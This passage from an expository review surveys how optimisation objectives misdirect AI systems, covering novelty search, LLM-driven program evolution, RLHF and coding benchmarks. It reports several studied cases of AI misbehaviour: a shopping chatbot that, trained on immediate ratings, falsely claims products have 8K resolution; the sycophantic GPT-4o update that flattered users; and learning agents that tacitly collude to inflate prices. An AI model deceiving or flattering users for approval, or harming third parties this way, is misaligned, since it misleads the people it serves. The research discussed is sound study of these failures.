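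Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem in general. A one-step system would leave Bob alone, because the benefit of influencing him comes later. But it would also choose clickbait, which a system with a longer horizon would avoid because clickbait erodes trust. We also can't tell from the mathematics which preferences are right. If the example used string quartets instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe a good music teacher with a reluctant pupil.

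*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline. In the feed example, if the baseline is no exposure and taste may rise by at most 0.1, the content's share of the feed can't exceed 0.2. Someone would still have to choose the baseline and the limit, but wouldn't have to decide which of the user's tastes is the real one.

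In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that people's responses to a language model changed with exposure. They adjusted the model to seek a personal relationship with users or to avoid one, and assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

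Over the same month, users reported increasing sadness when conversations ended, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Still, a developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated these versions' lasting appeal and missed users' growing attachment.

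### Agents acting for different people

Other AI systems also respond, often much faster than people do. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. They created 77 scenarios and ran them with up to five models. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of the study's four settings. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

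| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, groups of users shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

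A coordinator sees everyone's requests, whereas each separate agent starts with only its own user's, so some of the gap is due to missing information. But having the information was often not enough. In some clinic scenarios, a patient's details arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed one of these patients, at least one agent had all the details by the end. Opus 5's agents did better at the clinic when they could not message each other directly but could still read shared patient notes, succeeding 81.0 per cent of the time compared with 69.5 per cent in matching runs with direct messages.

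In the computing-budget scenarios, many agents in the larger groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. With the shared orders, the problem was often timing. The special request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent placed the order before the message had entered its context. When the checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5 per cent when they were just run again.

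Separate agents can outperform a coordinator. In the clinic task, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' scores in the table. In the computing-budget task, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped groups of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not groups of sixteen.

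The comparison also measures the separate agents by a group total that nobody asked them to maximise. An agent that reserves computing time for its own user may be doing what that user wants. The loss arises because each agent's objective leaves out the other users.

### A market where looking further ahead changes nothing

Agents can also adapt well to each other at everyone else's expense. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical model of a market with two learning agents, one on each side. The market maker sets how strongly each purchase or sale moves the price, and the market taker decides how much to trade. Both own cash and stock, and each tries to increase the total value of its holdings at the current market price.

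The model prices each trade so that the trade itself brings no expected profit. An agent's expected gain in one round is therefore κPI, where P is the price, I is the amount of stock the agent holds, and κ is the expected proportional change in price due to trading. If the price is 100, each agent holds 10 units and κ is 1 per cent, each agent's expected gain is 10. Both gain more when κ is higher, so simple learning rules lead them, without communication, to let purchases push the price up and to stop sales from pushing it down. The price rises further and further above the level that outside events would justify. If the stock were wheat, farmers might take the high price as a sign of scarcity and plant too much.

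Besides these myopic agents, Foscari and colleagues consider agents that maximise the growth of their wealth over an infinite horizon. These agents also learn to overprice, because their formula, though different, still rewards purchases that raise the price and penalises sales that lower it. Unlike the harm from clickbait, the harm in this market falls on people whose interests are not part of either agent's objective, whatever the horizon.

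The model excludes short selling, new supply and other forces that would pull down a real price. Foscari and colleagues use it to show that the incentive can exist, and do not expect real prices to rise without limit. They also say the incentive should disappear in a prediction market, where every bet that an event will happen has a matching bet that it won't, so the total holding is zero. A higher price then helps one side only by hurting the other, so the two agents no longer share an interest in raising it.

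## When following the objective misdirects the search

The two traders in the market model did exactly what their objectives rewarded, and this harmed other people. A search can also fail when its objective leaves nothing out, if the objective is deceptive, meaning that reaching the best result requires first passing through solutions that score worse.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares a search misdirected by its objective to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when people try to pull their fingers out. Pushing the fingers further in loosens it, so anyone who judged each move by how far the fingers had come out would never try the one that works.

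### From falling to walking

The search that produces a robot that falls forward instead of walking has the same difficulty. In Lehman and Stanley's simulation, a small neural network controls the robot's hips and knees, and the objective is the distance it covers in 15 seconds. An evolutionary search starts with a population of random networks, tests each one, and makes slightly altered copies of the best for the next round. The stepping stone to walking is a regular back-and-forth motion of the legs. A robot whose network produces this motion will usually still fall over, and if it covers less distance than the best robots that lunge forward, the search discards its network.

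Engineers often avoid this problem by building in a rhythm or starting with easier tasks, which works if they already know the intermediate steps. *Novelty search*, which Lehman and Stanley propose, doesn't need that knowledge. It rewards the robot for doing anything it hasn't done before. Once the robot has fallen in several different ways, it has to stay upright for longer to do something new, and eventually it has to walk.

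### The novelty search algorithm

Novelty search changes only the reward in an ordinary evolutionary search. Each round has five steps:

1. Test every candidate and record its behaviour as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Compare that behaviour with the behaviours of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and find the k most similar.
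3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from those k.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. Make slightly altered copies of the most novel candidates, and start again with them.

In symbols, the novelty of candidate x is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where μ_i is its ith nearest neighbour. If k is 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2. A robot that stops 10 and 14 metres from them has a novelty of 12, even if it has moved further from the exit. The search does check whether any candidate has reached the goal, so that it can stop, but getting closer earns nothing.

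Novelty search is narrower than trying everything, because a great many networks produce the same behaviour, and walls and gravity make many other behaviours impossible. Lehman and Stanley also used a method called NEAT, which starts with tiny networks and gradually adds connections, so the search tends to exhaust simple behaviours before it reaches complicated ones.

### Mazes with dead ends

Their main experiment used a simulated robot, controlled by a neural network, with sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit. One version of the search rewarded networks when the robot stopped close to the exit, and another when it stopped somewhere new. A third chose at random which networks to copy. The mazes contained dead ends that led close to the exit, and to solve the hard maze the robot had to go a long way in the wrong direction first. The table shows how many runs found a network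 that could reach the exit.

| Maze | Reward for closeness | Reward for novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Rewarding closeness to the goal solved the medium maze every time but took about three times as many tests as rewarding novelty, an average of 56,334 against 18,274. In the hard maze, it did no better than random choice. NEAT already protects unusual network structures from competition, and the networks did vary in structure, but they sent the robot into the same dead ends. The failure therefore didn't come from a lack of structural variety.

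The walking robot gave a less dramatic result. Over 50 runs with each reward, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the reward was distance. The best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance reward.

### How much depends on the description of behaviour

Novelty search follows no score, but someone still has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley tested several choices in the hard maze. The search worked about as well when they recorded the robot's position at 200 moments, a description 400 numbers long, as when they recorded only its final position. When they used a very coarse description that divided the maze into only 16 squares, the search still solved the maze but took about three times as long.

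Describing each robot by its distance from the exit made the results much worse. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because this description treats a robot in a dead end and one at a useful stepping stone as identical if they are equally far from the exit. Removing two outer walls made the results worse still, because robots could then wander into the open and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search thus still worked with a long description of behaviour, but it failed when the environment allowed unlimited easy and pointless novelty.

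Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. In a later replication of the maze experiment, novelty alone reached solutions fastest, while combining novelty with the original objective produced more exact ones.

### Whether ambitious goals need indirect routes

Lehman and Stanley draw the general lesson that people who want to achieve their highest goals must be willing to abandon them. The reason, according to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, is that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in choosing a direction. A beginner's distance from a simple goal is usually a fair guide to the next step, but measuring how closely an abacus resembles a computer would not have led anyone to the transistor.

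One test of this used Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, recounts how Kenneth Stanley and Brian Woolley set images found by Picbreeder users as targets for an evolutionary search. The search could not recreate them to the same standard. This supports the idea that similarity to a target is a poor guide. However, the users had not been aiming at those images either, and an undirected search would probably miss any particular image chosen in advance.

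The maze experiments don't show that pursuing an objective generally misdirects a search, because the designers put the dead ends there on purpose. When the outer walls were removed, abandoning the objective barely helped. AI systems have also found proofs of open mathematical problems by searching for them directly. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective. Their results do show that a search can fail completely because of its reward, when the same search would almost always succeed with a different one.

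### Keeping the best of each kind

A search can use both score and variety. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a method that keeps an archive of candidates in a grid. The designer chooses a few features, such as how long each of a robot's feet stays on the ground, and each cell holds the best-scoring candidate found for one combination of their values. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a fast runner can't displace a slow walker that uses its feet differently.

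This protects stepping stones that an ordinary search would discard. In the school example, a grid with a cell for each timetable would keep double-length lessons even though they scored 0, and a later change could add project work to them. The archive is also useful in itself, because it gives a robot other ways of moving if its usual one stops working.

The grid still depends on the designer's choice of features. If two promising ideas fall into the same cell, the search keeps only the one with the higher score at the time. An archive also can't preserve an idea the search never tried.

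### Language models that settle on one idea

In many current searches, a language model proposes candidates, a program scores them, and the scores go into the next prompt. These searches often improve quickly and then stall. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they stall because little is left to find or because the model has stopped proposing different ideas.

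The study distinguishes *candidates*, such as individual molecules or programs, from the *principles* behind them, such as a molecule's core structure or a way of dividing up a calculation. A search can produce a new candidate at every step while all of them follow the same principle. The study used three kinds of task, each with a known good solution as a reference.

| Task | Tests per run | Reference |
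|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule that scores well on five properties | 5,000 | Best of 100 earlier runs, with a score of 4.699 |
| Choose 5 of the 217 members of a network so that their average tracks the whole network | 10,850 | Published solution |
| Write fast code (a kernel) for an operation on a graphics chip (GPU) | 200 | Code written by experts |

Most runs paired ExLLM, an evolutionary search that also keeps a summary of past attempts, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash. Others used one of three different search methods or the older GPT-4o.

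Ran and colleagues looked for three signs of harmful collapse in a run. The first was that it ended far from the reference, for example with code at least twice as slow as the experts'. The second was that its best candidates relied on very few principles, and the third was that it almost stopped improving with at least 30 per cent of its tests left. A run with all three signs counted as "strong support" for collapse, and one that ended far from the reference but had only one of the other signs generally counted as "limited support".

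To count principles, they used an effective number that takes frequency into account:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_p \pi_p\ln\pi_p\Big)$$

Here π_p is the share of the best candidates that follow principle p. If 49 of the best 50 molecules share one core structure and the other has a different one, the effective number of core structures is only 1.1. The cut-off was three for molecules and two for GPU code. In the network task, the researchers measured how widely the search spread its choices over the network's members.

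Of the 161 assessable runs, 78.3 per cent showed evidence of collapse, and in 55.3 per cent the evidence was strong. With the four main language models, the effective number of core structures among the best molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6, although the molecules still looked moderately varied by a standard chemical measure. On the GPU tasks, 64 of the 80 runs with these models ended with at most two approaches and code that took at least twice as long to run as the experts' code. Of those 64 runs, 48 had also stalled early.

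The GPU runs also show how a search can lose a stepping stone. The search wrote dozens more programs using a new approach if the first one was faster than the best so far, but only a handful if it was slower. The experts' approach almost always started out slower than the current best, so a run could find the right idea and then drop it. This is a correlation, and the slow starters may have been harder to improve, but the pattern would be expected if speed is a deceptive objective on these tasks.

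Narrowing is harmless if the search has settled on something good. In a smaller network, where the researchers could check every possible choice, the searches narrowed but came within about 5 per cent of the best choice on average. On a simpler GPU operation, nearly all runs settled on one or two approaches and produced code more than twice as fast as the experts'. The 161 runs exclude these control tasks. Adding the 50 control runs, none of which showed collapse, would lower the share of runs showing collapse from 78 to about 60 per cent. That share therefore depends heavily on how many tasks still have room for improvement.

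### What extra variety achieved

The usual response to a stalled search is to make the proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tried this on the molecules from the start of each run. The first row of the table gives ExLLM's results with the four main language models without this change.

| Change | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Neither | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4.028 |
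| Some proposals made without a parent molecule | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 4.048 |
| More randomness in the model's output | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4.086 |
| Web and database search | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4.108 |
| Two language models | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.165 |
| Two models, one of them trained during the search | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.288 |

Of the 65 runs with added variety, 73.8 per cent still showed support for collapse, compared with 95 per cent of the 20 unchanged runs. Web search cut the share with strong support from 80 to 45 per cent. But the scores hardly moved towards the reference of 4.699, and only four of the 65 runs exceeded 4.6. Ran and colleagues conclude that the benefits of added variety are "limited and inconsistent". The last two rows also involve different language models, so variety may not explain their higher scores.

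Telling the models which principle to use had uneven effects. When the researchers described the core idea behind the best-known molecules from the start, DeepSeek's mean score rose from 3.998 to 4.699, equal to the reference, and Sonnet's rose from 3.975 to 4.617. GPT-5.4 improved to 4.264, and Qwen got slightly worse. On the GPU tasks, naming the experts' approach from the start improved 14 of 46 runs and worsened 21. A model can adopt a better approach and still fail to write a fast program with it. A general warning that the search might have settled too early did better, improving 28 of 48 runs and worsening 12.

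One of the search methods, PiEvo, keeps a list of principles and revises it when results are surprising. In one run, it stalled with 74 per cent of its tests left, and 90 per cent of its last 1,000 proposals were variations on a single strategy. The strategy did badly, but PiEvo had predicted that it would, so the poor results didn't lead it to revise its principles.

Choosing experiments for how much they could reveal may improve a search. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, combine a language model with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The system tests promising candidates and some whose scores are hard to predict. In antibody design, it found candidates with 18 per cent lower (better) binding energy than a language model that only reflected on its past results. In a molecular task with several objectives,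 its set of best trade-offs scored about 62 per cent higher. The study compares final results, so it doesn't show whether the gains came from trying more principles or from choosing better candidates within a few.

### Programs that evolve under a fixed score

Several well-known systems keep a fixed objective but maintain a varied collection of candidates. One is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 and which has improved data-centre scheduling and circuit designs. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). It balances score and variety with either a MAP-Elites grid or *islands*, which are separate populations that evolve side by side (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

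People still give systems like AlphaEvolve the problem statement, the starting program and usually the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In effect, they were looking for an objective that wouldn't misdirect the search.

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, also uses islands and rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones. One of its rules for choosing which program to alter next gives program i a weight of

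$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-F_{\text{med}})}}\times\frac{1}{1+N_i}$$

F_i is the program's score, F_med is the median score, N_i is the number of times the system has already built on the program, and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. The first factor is close to 1 for an excellent program and exactly 0.5 for a median one. An excellent program that already has three offspring gets a weight of about 0.25, while a median program with none gets 0.5. The rule gives modest programs a chance to become stepping stones.

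Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. It found a slightly better packing than AlphaEvolve's after testing only 150 programs, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applies the same idea to a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions instead of repeatedly improving one agent. In each round it selects parents from the archive, and each parent modifies itself to produce a new agent. A version with a mediocre score can therefore become the ancestor of a much better one. The agents can change their own tools and methods, but not the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents.

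Its successors alter those fixed parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a whole *clade* is, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. The aim is to recognise stepping stones by what they lead to. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that another successor, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for self-modification editable.

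### Archives compared with simpler searches

An impressive result from a system with an archive doesn't show that the archive was responsible. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. The first method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, prompting the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six.

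They also found that part of ShinkaEvolve's success with the circles came from expert hints in its prompt about good arrangements. It found the record packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them.

The samples are small, with only one ShinkaEvolve run on each of the nine problems. The simple methods also did badly on one problem, finding the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its higher score can't be attributed to its archive either.

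A comparison that favours archives has a similar weakness. CodeEvolve combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that the system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems under matched budgets. But all three systems use some kind of archive, and CodeEvolve also differs from the others in its prompts and how it refines programs.

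Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, controlled the cost more strictly. They gave each search 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about four dollars, on each of 40 programming-contest problems with no known exact solution. Each search received its programs' results on five public test cases, but the final scores came from hidden cases.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Mean score |
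|---|---|---|
| Fresh programs only, with no revision | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as reimplemented for the study | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Short chains of revisions, each starting from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: short chains, most of them starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

The archive used many tokens, because old programs filled almost half of each prompt that asked for a new program. ShinkaEvolve also gained less from each program it tested. Even with twice as many tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve in a related test with 50 public cases. A reimplementation of OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below the two searches with short chains.

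Revising a program in response to its test results is a form of score-climbing, and it worked well here. The short chains that started from scratch also tried new approaches regularly, without an archive. It is unclear how much that helped, because with 50 public cases the three searches in the table that revised programs performed too similarly to tell apart.

Building on the best program so far occasionally made the search fail completely. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In all nine, the best program it had found passed none of the public tests, and every chain meant to build on the best program started from that one. When Xu and colleagues restricted FlashEvolve to building on programs that passed at least one test, two of three runs found a valid solution.

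An archive might help in a longer search. ShinkaEvolve was still improving when its tokens ran out, and it gained 54 points when the budget doubled. Four dollars is a small budget for an important problem, and systems such as AlphaEvolve can run for far longer.

The contests also differ from the hard maze in how far the search can move in one step. NEAT changes a network slightly each time, so a dip in the score can stop it permanently. A language model can write a complete program from the problem statement and use an entirely different algorithm the next time, so it can often get past the dip. That probably explains why novel behaviour helped so much in the maze and an archive helped so little in the contests. When the search has to develop a poor first attempt over many steps, as with the experts' approach to GPU code, relying on the score alone looks much riskier. An archive of principles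 might rescue those runs, but this is untested because the searches that Ran and colleagues studied generally didn't keep one.

More variety also can't help a search reach a solution it has no way to express. Gideoni and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 on one of their nine problems, an inequality where a smaller bound is better. The researchers then rewrote the problem to let the search cover a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, an improvement about twenty times as large. Yu and colleagues reserve the word "discovery" for this kind of step, which changes what a search can reach, but here people made the change.

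## Language models trained on quick approval and passing tests

The searches in the last section use a score to choose among a model's outputs. Developers also use scores to train the model itself and to decide whether to release a new version. The easiest scores to collect measure whether people like an answer, whether code passes its tests and whether the model behaves well in a set of test scenarios.

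When a model scores well and then disappoints people, the horizon may have been too short, the score may have omitted something, or the model may not have been good enough at the task. Each problem needs a different remedy. Waiting a month before scoring a program won't help if the score still omits readability, and changing what the score measures won't help if the model can't write the program. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that keep the same model and vary one thing in its training or testing.

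### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Most chatbots learn partly from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which uses the kind of reward model described earlier. People usually give ratings at the end of a conversation, before they have acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such a rating is a forecast of how the advice will turn out, and that a chatbot can raise it by making the person too optimistic.

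Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A certain set has only a 10 per cent chance of being suitable, but the chatbot's description leaves the shopper believing that the chance is 90 per cent. Let b be the shopper's belief after the conversation, P the prediction of a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation, and U the value of the purchase. Then

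$$\text{foresight: }\mathbb{E}_{b}[U]=0.9-0.1=0.8\qquad\qquad\text{hindsight: }\mathbb{E}_{P}[U]=0.1-0.9=-0.8$$

With an honest description, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. Foresight ratings therefore reward the exaggeration, and hindsight ratings reward honesty. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it overrates the television, it will still reward a sale, but the chatbot can't raise the simulator's estimate by what it tells the shopper.

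Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper's true utility was −1 if they bought a product that lacked the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers trained small Llama models on about 10,000 comparisons, with a larger language model acting as shopper, rater and simulator. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. For the other, the rater first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature.

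Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, so the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely described two products as having 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly stated that none did. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

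The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and gave half of them each version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots did almost equally well on the first rating, so a company that used that rating to choose between them could not have told which one was misleading its customers.

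The short horizon explains this failure well. Both versions started from the same model and had the same product information, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference. However, a rater with access to the product table could have caught the false claims during the conversation. The horizon mattered because the rater couldn't check the advice and had to learn from the outcome.

The experiment is an easy case for hindsight, because the outcome immediately follows the purchase and a single check can confirm it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with long, complicated consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. None of the ratings used in training came from people. Safety researchers also disagree about whether more capable systems should learn from outcomes at all.

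### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a widely used product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

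The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement. As in the earlier school example, testing the changes one at a time did not show how they would interact.

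Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call".

An omitted feature explains OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o better than a short horizon does, since the launch process did not measure sycophancy and gave little weight to the people who noticed something wrong. In its first statement, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which suggests that the horizon was too short. But detecting the problem did not take months of data. Some testers had sensed it before the release, and the company could see it clearly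 within two days of completing the rollout. A lack of ability is not a plausible explanation, because the previous version had behaved better and OpenAI restored it.

The short horizon may still explain why users approved of the answers. Someone who enjoys hearing that a rash plan is brilliant may regret it later, as the shoppers did. But OpenAI's account has no figures on what users did after the conversations, and the company called its explanation of the causes an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

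OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch evaluations. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which makes it less likely to neglect qualities that are hard to measure in favour of those that are easy to count.

### Code that passes its tests

An automated test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Tests are quick and can be run repeatedly, so developers use them to train and compare coding models. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes that problem's tests. In the projects themselves, a contributor proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it.

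In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The model's code passed the tests written by human developers 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had problems such as bad formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed, on tasks that took maintainers an average of 1.3 hours to do from scratch.

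The earlier sample was tiny, and METR's staff did not maintain those projects. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them who had written the code. To allow for inconsistent judgement, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50.

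The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 points below the models' benchmark scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. They rejected some because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the original problem.

The objections to style and documentation are clearly about features that the tests don't measure but a maintainer can see on the day the code arrives. Maintainers care about readable code largely because somebody will have to change it later, so their review also serves as a surrogate for how hard the code will be to maintain. By contrast, code that doesn't solve the problem shows a lack of ability that incomplete tests failed to detect.

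METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. Code quality was already improving by autumn 2025, when the newest of the five models came out, and that improvement accounted for most of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

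Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that contributors often write tests to check one particular solution, and these tests can reject other working solutions. This was rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one.

### Agents that build on their own code

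A maintainer reviewing code has to predict how hard it will be to change, but researchers can also test this by having an agent change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. The agent writes a program for the first stage and extends it at each later stage, given only the new requirements and its own earlier code. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for two more languages, a harder kind of search, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. An agent that writes every part of the tool specifically for Python has to rewrite much of it later.

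None of the 15 models completed any of the problems. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8 per cent of the 196 stages. It passed every test for the new requirements at 28.1 per cent of stages.

The researchers also measured *erosion*, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. They multiply the number of independent paths through each function, c, by the square root of its length in lines, L. Erosion is the share of the total that lies in functions with more than ten paths:

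$$\text{erosion}=\frac{\sum_{c_f>10}c_f\sqrt{L_f}}{\sum_{f}c_f\sqrt{L_f}}$$

If a program has one function of 100 lines with 25 paths and five functions of 25 lines with 5 paths each, the large function contributes 250 and the small ones contribute 125 in total, so erosion is 250/375, or 0.67. The agents' average was 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source projects. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and in 53 per cent of the human projects. In one run, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

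A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that the agent failed later stages mainly because it had neglected upkeep. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. If tangled code had been the main reason for later failures, cleaner code should have helped. Erosion is itself a proxy, and over a handful of stages it seems to have had little to do with whether the agent could make the next change.

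The later stages might also be harder whatever code the agent starts from. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of the agent's own earlier changes. They gave each agent the same task twice, once starting from code containing the human developers' earlier changes and once from code containing its own. They used 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 real Python projects, with five coding systems and two language models, which gave 1,996 paired results.

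Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 14 points when success also required passing the tests from all the earlier tasks, but two thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed at least one of those tests. In one sequence, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting up a file, then failed the next task because it reused that logic. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

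Pan and colleagues then looked only at cases where the agent's code passed every earlier test and had not already solved the next task. In these cases, agents did 2.7 points better with their own code than with the developers' (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). So the disadvantage came almost entirely from mistakes that the agents had already made, and agents found working code no harder to extend when an agent had written it. Lack of ability explains most of this result.

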